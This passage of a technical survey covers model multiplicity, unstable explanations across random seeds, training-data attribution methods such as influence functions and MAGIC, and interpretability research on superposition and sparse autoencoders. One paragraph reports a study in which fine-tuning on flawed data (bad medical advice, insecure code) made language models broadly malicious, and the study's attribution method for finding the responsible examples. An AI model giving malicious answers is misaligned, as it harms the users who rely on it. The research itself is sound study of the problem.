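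These figures come from a deliberate search for models that disagree, so they overstate what ordinary retraining would change. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on their coefficients, the ambiguity on the COMPAS data fell to 10 per cent and the discrepancy to 7 per cent. Arrests are also hard to predict, and the best linear model was wrong about 33 per cent of the time, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Two models can give opposite yes-or-no predictions for a person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error plus the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, that limit is about 66 per cent for these data, but only 11 per cent when the best model has an error of 5 per cent.

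Models that agree on every yes-or-no decision may still predict very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two such models predict risks of 9.3 and 40.0 per cent for the same person. With a cutoff at 50 per cent, a lender would make the same decision using either model. If the interest rate depended on the risk, the applicant could pay much more under the second model.

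Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks on tables and images, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. Changing the order of the data, or which neurons training temporarily switched off, generally produced more networks close to the best accuracy, and these disagreed less. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of how much their predictions conflict.

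### Rankings of inputs

People often summarise a complex model by ranking its inputs, usually by the average size of each input's attribution score. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested how much such rankings change when a model is retrained. Their models used 47 inputs to predict whether 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air or by truck and ship. The researchers trained each kind of model 100 times, used SHAP to rank the inputs in the first 20 runs, and compared all 190 pairs of those rankings.

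Over all 47 inputs, the average rank correlation was 0.92 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.79 for random forests and boosting. The ensembles were more stable in their most important inputs than this suggests, because the correlation also reflects the order of dozens of inputs with scores near zero, which hardly matters. For the five highest-ranked inputs, Balfaqih and Arief divided the number that two lists shared by the number that appeared on either. This averaged 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for forests, so two lists typically shared four or five inputs. For one of the neural networks it was 0.38, or two or three shared inputs. Changing the seed also changed which shipments the models trained on, so not all of this variation comes from random training.

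Rankings can also be very stable. On data from elite football, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. But in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained networks five times each on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and the importance scores of individual pixel values were essentially uncorrelated between runs. Pixels are a hard test because neighbouring ones carry much the same information, so a network can often use either. Scores were least stable for inputs that were weakly important or highly correlated with others.

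Correlated inputs can also make rankings unstable in ordinary tables. Caraker and colleagues proved that correlation can make a faithful and stable ranking impossible, and they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. In their lending example, income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated, and each might rank first in about half of 20 retrainings. A lender that reports the top input as the main reason for a refusal would then give a different reason depending on the random seed. A reversal rate near one-half is the extreme case, in which the data provide no grounds for preferring either input.

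Boosting is especially prone to this because its trees depend on one another. Once an early tree has split on income, the remaining errors contain less of the pattern that income and the debt ratio could both explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that importance tends to concentrate on whichever correlated input the early splits used, and that other training settings can move it to a different one. In a forest, each tree is trained separately, so the choices of input partly average out across trees. *Local MDI+* (2025) proposes a new importance score for forests because existing scores still select different inputs when only the seed changes.

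In the networks that Apicella and colleagues trained on tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused more disagreement about the most important inputs than other sources of randomness did, even when two networks made the same prediction. In the networks trained on images, the sources of randomness had more similar effects.

Caraker and colleagues report that averaging the scores over at least 25 boosted models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent. Gyawali and colleagues averaged scores from different stages of a single training run, which helped considerably with the digits but only a little with the photographs. An average over 25 models summarises well what the training procedure tends to produce, but it explains a particular refusal less well, because only one of those models made the decision.

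### Aligning the neurons of two networks

Two networks can have very different weights simply because their neurons are in a different order. Suppose network A computes

2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 4)

and network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. At x = 4 both output 6. If someone averages the weights position by position, both neurons become max(0, x − 2.5), each with an output weight of 0.5, and the output at x = 4 drops to 1.5. Swapping B's neurons before averaging gives back the original network.

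Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) applied this idea in *Git Re-Basin* to networks trained separately from different random weights. Trying every order of the units is impossible, since a ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 of them. Their fastest method takes one layer at a time, finds the order that brings its weights closest to those of the other network, and repeats until nothing improves, which takes seconds to a few minutes. They then measured the barrier along the straight line between the two sets of weights, which is how far the loss rises above the average loss of the two original networks.

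Reordering removed the whole barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. It also did so for ResNets trained on small photographs, but only when the layers were several times wider than usual. On ImageNet it removed 67 per cent of it. The remaining barrier might be due to real differences between the networks, a better order that the method failed to find, or other symmetries such as rescaling. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks by hand that no reordering could align, so the method's success depends on how training works as well as on the architecture.

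Two networks with no barrier between them can still compute different functions. On the digits, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. That couldn't happen if the aligned networks were identical, because their average would be identical too. In another experiment, two networks trained on separate sets of photographs with very different mixes of categories. After alignment, their average had a lower loss on the combined data than either network.

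Combining more than two networks is harder. The original procedure aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a poor network. The paper's method therefore merges the networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on.

Relabelling neurons thus accounts for much of the difference between the weights of separately trained networks, but for none of the difference between their predictions. On ImageNet, relabelling removes two-thirds of the loss barrier, but it cannot remove the disagreement that D'Amour and colleagues found on 16 per cent of photographs. The loss barrier and the disagreement rate measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single percentage for how much of the difference is due to relabelling. Researchers should align networks before comparing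 individual neurons, but alignment does not change the decision for a refused applicant who would have been accepted under another random seed.

### Is one of the good models simple?

Breiman thought that accurate prediction generally required complex models. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The test errors he reported support his view much more on some problems than on others.

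| Data set | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses Breiman's own observation to argue against this conclusion. If many models are about equally good, they may fill a region around some complex function, and a large enough region also contains simpler functions. Suppose the most accurate curve for default risk by age has many bends but stays within one percentage point of a curve with only one. If the data can't distinguish curves that differ by less than two points, the simple curve is as good as the complex one.

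Rudin expects this on noisy problems, where people with identical inputs have different outcomes. Noise makes complex models overfit, so the analyst has to use simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. The simple models Rudin has in mind are also better than Breiman's. They include scorecards, additive models with one curve per input, and small trees optimized as a whole. The single trees in the table were built one split at a time.

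Rudin's work on New York's manholes supports the argument. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from messy records, some from the 1880s, and found that boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also read the logistic regression and point out problems in the data, and fixing those made the predictions more accurate. In the 2018 paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a computer learned from Florida data. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This comparison shows that COMPAS's 130 factors were unnecessary, but it doesn't test the rules against a forest or a network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.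 However, Rudin cites other studies that found little difference between machine-learning methods in predicting recidivism.

Having many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple, though. The 50 ResNet-50 copies were equally accurate and often disagreed, yet no known scorecard or small decision tree comes close to their accuracy on photographs. The good models have to fill a region that simple functions can reach, not just be numerous and scattered. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

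Accuracy comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Tree-based Methods* and Refaeli and colleagues each report datasets where leaving out some or all interactions did not reduce accuracy, although larger interactions helped predict bicycle rentals. In the freight study, forests got 86.8 per cent of test cases right, boosting 86.7, the largest network 85.0 and logistic regression 84.3. The 2.5-point gap between forests and logistic regression is about 30 of the 1,193 shipments in each test. Balfaqih and Arief didn't try an additive model with curves, which might have closed some of this gap. The ensembles relied mainly on quantity, price and weight, whose effects may not be linear.

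Rudin also writes that neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't. That now looks too strong, since TabPFN-3, one of the newest pretrained networks for tables, usually did slightly better than boosted trees at predicting loan defaults. Even a small improvement may be worth having, but a lender that has never fitted a good additive model doesn't know how much accuracy its black box adds. For loans, arrests and many medical tables, opaque models can probably often be avoided with little loss of accuracy, but for images and language that is still a hope.

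Replacing a complex model with a simple one is different from explaining it, and reviews of the field often confuse the two, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). A simple model of equal accuracy may give many people different predictions, as the linear models on the COMPAS data did, so its rules can't be used to justify the decisions of the model it replaced.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

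To test whether the explanation method was at fault when two models' explanations differed, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest with their average values. The predicted probability of air freight changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points when they replaced five random inputs. SHAP had therefore found inputs that each model used. Yet between different kinds of model, the lists of the top five inputs had an average overlap of only 0.44, or about three shared inputs. The logistic regression relied heavily on the destination country, and the forest on the properties of the shipment. Both explanations can be right about their models, but neither establishes why the agency that shipped the supplies chose air or sea.

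Instability is therefore a bigger problem for finding causes than for explaining a single decision. A refused applicant needs the reasons behind the decision of the model that was used, and those can be correct even if another seed would have produced different ones. The applicant might still fairly object that the decision was arbitrary. Marx and colleagues propose that developers report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, so that people can challenge such decisions. For a scientist who wants to know what causes default or disease, reasons that change with the seed are a warning that the data are not enough to answer the question.

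Getting the same explanation from every training run doesn't prove that the model relies on the right features either, because every run learns from the same data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so 50 networks trained with different random seeds might well all rely on them.

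## Experiments that remove training examples and retrain

The direct way to test how much a model depends on a borrower's record is to delete the record, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Changing the seed cannot test this, because every run learns from the same records. Testing every record would take 150,000 training runs, so researchers make a manageable number of deletions and use the results to check estimates from influence functions and similar formulas.

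### Scoring the estimates

Many tests delete a batch of training examples at once. The tester takes a method's estimates of how much each borrower in the training data affects one applicant's predicted risk, picks a random set of borrowers, and adds up their effects to estimate what risk the model would predict without them. The tester then deletes those borrowers, retrains the model and records the risk it now predicts. The table shows invented results for five random deletions.

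| Deletion | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9% | 9.6% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 9.2% | 9.1% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9.8% | 10.5% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10.1% | 11.9% | 4 | 5 |
| E | 10.4% | 11.2% | 5 | 4 |

The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of deletions and d is the difference between the two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the predictions put every deletion in the right order, and a score near 0 means that they are no better than guesses. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, average this correlation over many test cases and use the common name for the result, the linear datamodeling score.

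The score measures only how well a method orders the changes. Shrinking every predicted change to a tenth of its size would leave the score at 0.8, so a method can score well and still be badly wrong about how much a group of borrowers matters.

Randomness in training also lowers the score. If each retraining uses a new seed, the actual risks change for reasons unrelated to the deleted borrowers. When the seed changes the risk as much as the deletions do, even exact predictions of every deletion's average effect would have an expected correlation of only about 0.7 with the actual risks. Testers can reduce this noise by retraining several times for each deletion and averaging the risks.

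### Early tests on neural networks

In 2017, Koh and Liang deleted training examples one at a time, retrained the model after each deletion, and compared the results with estimates from influence functions. According to Brophy and colleagues, the estimates are close to the retraining results for shallow models whose loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, but are typically poor for larger networks. Samyadeep Basu and co-authors called influence functions in deep learning fragile in a 2021 paper. They found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones, and that their quality could depend on whether training included a penalty on large weights.

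Juhan Bae and co-authors argued in 2022 that the formula, as usually computed, approximates how the finished network would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. The calculation starts from the finished network, and its damping discourages large moves away from the current weights. Leave-one-out retraining, by contrast, starts again from random weights. Zhu and Cangelosi note that influence scores may still agree with the change Bae and co-authors describe when they fail to match retraining. That agreement counts in the scores' favor, but they still predict the effect of a real deletion poorly.

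### Rare examples

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang avoided the formula by training many image networks on random subsets of the data, then comparing the networks trained on a given photograph with those trained without it. This takes far less computation than leave-one-out retraining because every network can be used to assess the effect of every photograph. In the settings that Brophy and colleagues took from them, 4,000 models are each trained on 70 per cent of the data, so any given example is used to train about 2,800 models and left out of about 1,200.

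The comparison measures memorisation. If 90 per cent of the networks trained on a photograph label it correctly and only 20 per cent of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang found high scores for unusual and mislabelled photographs. They also found test photographs that networks tended to get right only if one particular training photograph, usually a close look-alike, was in the data. They argue that networks memorise because large data sets contain many kinds of case that occur only once or twice, and a network can't predict such cases well without memorising the few examples it has.

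One training example explains most of a prediction of this kind. The method may overestimate how often this happens, because leaving out 30 per cent of the data also removes many similar photographs that could have replaced the missing one. Training sets often have millions of examples, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing one generally has little effect on a model's overall behaviour.

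### Influential sets in boosted trees

A small set of records might explain a refusal that no single record explains. Brophy and colleagues compared eight ways of ranking training examples by influence in boosted trees, using 22 data sets and four popular programs. In one test, they removed the top-ranked examples for a given case, retrained the model and measured how much the prediction worsened. Leave-one-out retraining, often treated as the gold standard, finds the most influential single example by definition, but it did poorly at finding influential sets.

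The reason seems to be that deleting one record can change where the trees split. Suppose a split on income scores slightly better than one on credit use, and deleting any one of 50 borrowers would reverse that order. All 50 have the same large leave-one-out effect, but deleting ten of them still reverses the choice only once. The top of the ranking then fills up with borrowers whose effects don't add together. Methods that hold the splits fixed found influential sets more reliably. BoostIn, which also ignores the cascade of changes from one tree to the next, on average gave better estimates than its competitors in most of the tests.

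### MAGIC and the fixed seed

Ilyas and Engstrom obtained much better estimates for neural networks by changing the problem slightly. They fixed the random seed, so that the same data always produced the same network, and then predicted how that network would have turned out without some of its training examples. Because no randomness is left, perfect predictions are possible in principle.

Their method, MAGIC, differentiates backwards through the training run, unlike the recursion in the section on formulas. It starts from one applicant's prediction and adds up each borrower's contribution at each step. A single backward pass gives the effect of every borrower on that prediction. The pass needs the network's state at every step in reverse order, so the program stores some states and recomputes the rest.

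When a random 1 per cent of the training data was deleted, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that the researchers trained further to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of the two methods it was compared with, EK-FAC and the gradient-based TRAK, were not of the right order of magnitude.

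The test favours MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that earlier methods estimate how a newly trained network would behave on average, but the test measures how well they predict one fixed run. Averaging MAGIC's estimates over several seeds should also predict average behaviour well, though it would take more computation.

MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full data set, so it becomes less accurate as deletions grow towards 20 per cent of the data. It also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard ones do not. If a slight change in the weight given to one borrower in training can make the result jump, adding up the borrowers' individual scores cannot predict it well. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps are enough to make training smooth. They treat the network after those steps as a fixed starting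 point, so the scores leave out anything it learned before that point.

For each prediction it analyzes, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the network. EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one prediction on the photographs, but their total computation stays roughly constant as the number of predictions grows, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. A lender could run MAGIC for a disputed refusal but probably not for every applicant.

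Scores close to 1 show that the effect of a small deletion is close to the sum of the effects of the individual examples removed. That sum could come from a few large effects or from thousands of tiny ones.

### Training noise

When the seed varies between training runs, the resulting variation in predictions can easily hide the effect of one borrower. Suppose the predicted risk for an applicant has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds, and deleting a certain borrower lowers the average by 0.02 points. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the lender would have to train about 80,000 networks with the borrower and 80,000 without. If deleting a group of borrowers changed the average by 2 points, eight networks with the group and eight without would be enough.

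Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore describe the leave-one-out test as "not broken, just noisy". They argue that the poor agreement Basu and co-authors reported doesn't necessarily count against influence functions, because even a good method would match a single noisy retraining badly. They define influence as the change in the whole distribution of predictions, over many training runs, when the example is removed. One version of this measures the change in the average prediction, which they show the linear datamodeling score already tests.

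Other versions can pick out different examples. In a small artificial regression problem, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Removing a borrower like the second point would make an applicant's result depend more on the seed. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would reduce this variation, and retraining confirmed that it did.

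They also showed that influence functions do not require the loss to have a single lowest point. If training converges to any local minimum, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, then under some further conditions differentiating through the run gives the influence function at that minimum plus a component in the flat directions. The proof does not cover runs that stop early. On a data set about concrete, estimates from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions.

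Retraining with a fixed seed is appropriate for explaining a decision to a refused applicant, because that decision came from one trained network. Someone choosing which records to keep for next year's model doesn't know how that model's seed will affect the result, so they need the distribution of results across seeds.

### Facts and procedures in language models

Retraining a large language model even once is very expensive, so studies of such models mostly estimate the effect of removing examples. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC influence functions to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million documents from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual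 questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 per cent, for the correct answer.

The answer was in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 7.4 per cent of its mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop for factual questions to the larger model's more obscure questions, such as the year a particular library opened. These percentages only roughly indicate how often a correct answer depends on documents that state it, because some answers may have been missing from the sampled documents and the researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

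The mathematical answers depended more on documents that showed a method. For questions about the slope between two points, the 100 most influential documents often included a formula or code for calculating slopes. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found a step of the solution, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents that ranked below the top 500.

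To check the method, Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed the documents from a smaller data set used for fine-tuning, which means training a model further for particular tasks, rather than from the original training data. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method in general, but it doesn't test the rankings of the five million documents.

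### Withholding a grammatical pattern

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on language models small enough to train from scratch, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a grammatical pattern and filtered out the sentences that contained it. They then trained one model on all the text and another on the filtered text. When only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

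The researchers tested whether a model had learned a pattern by giving it pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model passed if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy after training on all the text, then after training with the pattern withheld.

| Correct example | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
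|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself | 58.1 → 61.7% | 59.6 → 56.9% | 74.7 → 30.5% | 75.0 → 49.9% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 34.0 → 18.0% | 41.0 → 26.0% | 73.0 → 46.0% | 86.0 → 54.0% |
| There are few cars | 91.7 → 68.5% | 97.1 → 87.5% | 98.1 → 93.4% | 98.1 → 91.3% |
| Which girls ran? | 21.8 → 12.6% | 22.0 → 19.5% | 39.3 → 27.8% | 58.7 → 44.5% |

With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, withholding the sentences reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every pattern except "There are few cars". The filter for that pattern missed 22 per cent of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. In a large body of text, it would leave many such sentences behind, which may be why withholding them had less effect on this pattern than it did at 68 million tokens.

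Sindlinger and colleagues then tested three versions of influence functions on the pairs that only the model trained on all the text got right. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature, TrackStar makes a rough correction, and K-FAC uses Kronecker factoring without the refinement that makes it EK-FAC. For each pair, the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. The next table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the withheld pattern, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

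| Correct example | Pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| There are few cars | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Which girls ran? | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best of the influence methods on all four patterns, but for three of them, about half or more of its top ten sentences lacked the pattern. Many of these sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". The filter may have missed the pattern in others, since it caught only 62 per cent of the examples of "Which girls ran?" in the hand-checked sample. An ordinary keyword search found sentences with the right pattern every time for "himself", matched K-FAC for "Which girls ran?", and did worse on the other two.

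### Withholding facts

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues studied statements that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and used only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They removed the sentences containing both names, and those containing just one if that name wasn't too common. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5 per cent of 3,221 facts right, and a model trained without those sentences still got 17.3 per cent right. Of the ten sentences each method ranked highest, at best 26 per cent mentioned both names, or 35 per cent for a model trained on different text. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of sentences mentioned only one of the names.

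Training noise makes these results harder to interpret, because each comparison used a single seed and the two models were trained on their data in different orders. On Wikipedia, only the model trained on all the text answered 261 facts correctly, but only the model trained on less text answered another 158 correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of the 158 by the removal of competing answers. A model trained without text about Warsaw, for example, is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. If chance accounts for the rest, it probably accounts for many of the 261 as well, and attribution methods can't be expected to find the sentences responsible for those. The problem is milder for "himself", where 354 pairs favored one model and 103 the other.

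The percentages also depend on the scoring rule. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities for sentence length, K-FAC's result rose from 30.3 to 46.2 per cent for "himself" and fell from 50.9 to 27.5 per cent for "anymore", although only eight pairs remained for "anymore". K-FAC was still the best of the three methods on every pattern, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

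### Few responsible examples, or very many

A prediction depends on a few training examples when they are the only ones of their kind and the model is flexible enough to fit them separately. Deleting such an example changes the prediction because no other example in the data can replace it. This happens with Feldman and Zhang's look-alike photographs, and with the patient whose predicted risk comes from a forest's narrow peak around one earlier patient.

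When a pattern is common, the remaining examples make up for a missing one. If 5,000 borrowers show that heavy credit use goes with default, deleting any one changes almost nothing, but deleting all 5,000 could change many decisions. A leave-one-out effect near zero therefore does not mean that an example is irrelevant. The sentences with "himself" and similar words probably work this way. The largest model could only guess without them, yet few of them can have mattered much individually.

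Ruis and colleagues found only partial support for the natural expectation that a language model's factual answers depend on a few documents and its mathematical answers on very many. Individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it. They also warn that noise could explain the difference, because the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

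When many training examples contribute to a model's behaviour, looking for influential groups makes more sense. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on data sets in which half the examples contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. This made the models' answers more malicious in general. Removing the most influential examples and retraining substantially reduced the effect. The researchers found that measuring influence on one particular answer tends to favour training examples with similar wording, so they measured influence on a pattern of activity inside the network that represents malice. This worked better with the same amount of computation.

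An ordinary loan refusal might depend on thousands of past borrowers, too many for a useful list. If most of them had high credit use and low incomes, the lender could give the applicant that description instead. But the influential borrowers may not have anything so simple in common.

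## Inspections of neurons inside trained networks

Deleting records and retraining can show which borrowers a refusal depends on, but not what the network does with the applicant's inputs. To study that, researchers inspect the hidden neurons. One neuron in the loan network computed max(0, 2 × income − 0.1 × credit use − 3), with income in thousands. It combines two inputs, but a loan officer might still label it "earns enough for the credit in use". If all 128 hidden neurons had labels like this, the network would have a one-to-one link between neurons and concepts, and the lender could explain a refusal using those concepts instead of 4,929 weights and biases.

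Neurons are a natural place to look for concepts because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A neuron fires when its output is well away from zero, and reordering and rescaling the neurons doesn't change which cases make a given neuron fire. But many neurons seem to fire for several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, one neuron fired for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

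### Five concepts in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and co-authors at Anthropic built toy networks to see whether training could produce this. A typical one has five inputs, each giving the strength of one concept. The network squeezes the five inputs into two numbers and then has to reconstruct all five:

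h = Wx
x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The ten weights in W give each concept an arrow in the plane, and h is the sum of the arrows of the concepts present. The network reconstructs each concept by computing how far h points along that concept's arrow, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, and errors on important concepts count for more.

The result depended on sparsity, or how often each concept was absent. When all five concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with the arrows spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon.

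Two concepts with opposite arrows share a single number, which is positive for one and negative for the other. The pentagon is harder to picture, so the table gives a numerical example. It shows what the network reconstructs when each concept is either absent (0) or present (1), each arrow has a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447.

| Concepts present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
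| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the network reconstructs it perfectly. When two neighbouring concepts are present together, both come out too strong. When concepts 1 and 3 are present together, the reconstruction is completely wrong, because their arrows add up to a short arrow that points at concept 2. The network then outputs concept 2, which is absent, and misses concepts 1 and 3.

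These mistakes matter only if concepts often occur together. If each of the five is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81 per cent of cases. That falls to 8 per cent if each is present 10 per cent of the time, and to one case in a thousand if each is present 1 per cent of the time. Sharing space therefore does a network more good than harm when concepts are rare, and most of the things people write about or photograph are rare.

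The two hidden numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. If the first arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the first number is 1.20 for concept 1, 0.37 for concepts 2 and 5, and −0.97 for concepts 3 and 4. It responds to all five concepts, so it doesn't correspond to any particular one.

The toy networks show that ordinary training can lead to superposition, but not that it does so in real networks. Elhage and co-authors chose the concepts and usually made them independent. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, and real concepts such as "cat" and "whiskers" tend to occur together.

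### Pulling the concepts apart

If concepts share neurons, one might be able to separate them by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the activity of the first network, written as a list of numbers a, by way of a longer list s:

s = max(0, Ea + c)
â = Ds + d

Training minimises |a − â|² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …). The second term penalises activity in s, so only a few of the autoencoder's units are on at once. Given the two hidden numbers from the pentagon network, an autoencoder with five units could learn one unit for each arrow and so recover the five concepts. But the analyst has to choose the number of units. With ten, some concepts might split in two, so the number of concepts an autoencoder finds depends partly on that choice.

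Anthropic's 2023 study applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 units, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder units by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

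A unit that people can interpret isn't necessarily one that the network uses. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on the same part of the same language model, changing only the random seed. Only about 30 per cent of the units were shared between seeds. Some older kinds of autoencoder were more stable, but with this kind, two analysts using the same network, data and method could explain the same prediction by largely different lists of concepts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, separate teams' maps of the same model also disagreed, and a unit that seemed to mean "God" could also fire on vaguely religious text or on text with no logical connection to religion.

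Autoencoders can find meaningful-looking units even in a network that has learned nothing. When researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the usual overall interpretability scores often didn't distinguish these models from trained ones. One likely reason is that text is made up of many rare concepts, and a random network largely preserves that structure. For example, each word enters an untrained model as its own random list of numbers, so an autoencoder can easily learn a unit that responds only to "Paris". Some units in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a high average score isn't enough to show that they do.

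These results are evidence against using autoencoders to recover a network's own concepts, but not against superposition, since the concepts could overlap and still be hard to separate. A more radical possibility is that networks contain far fewer overlapping concepts than researchers thought.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence, including the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now says the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point.

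The new label accounts for behaviour that the old one, "cats and cars", doesn't. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. He also counts more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

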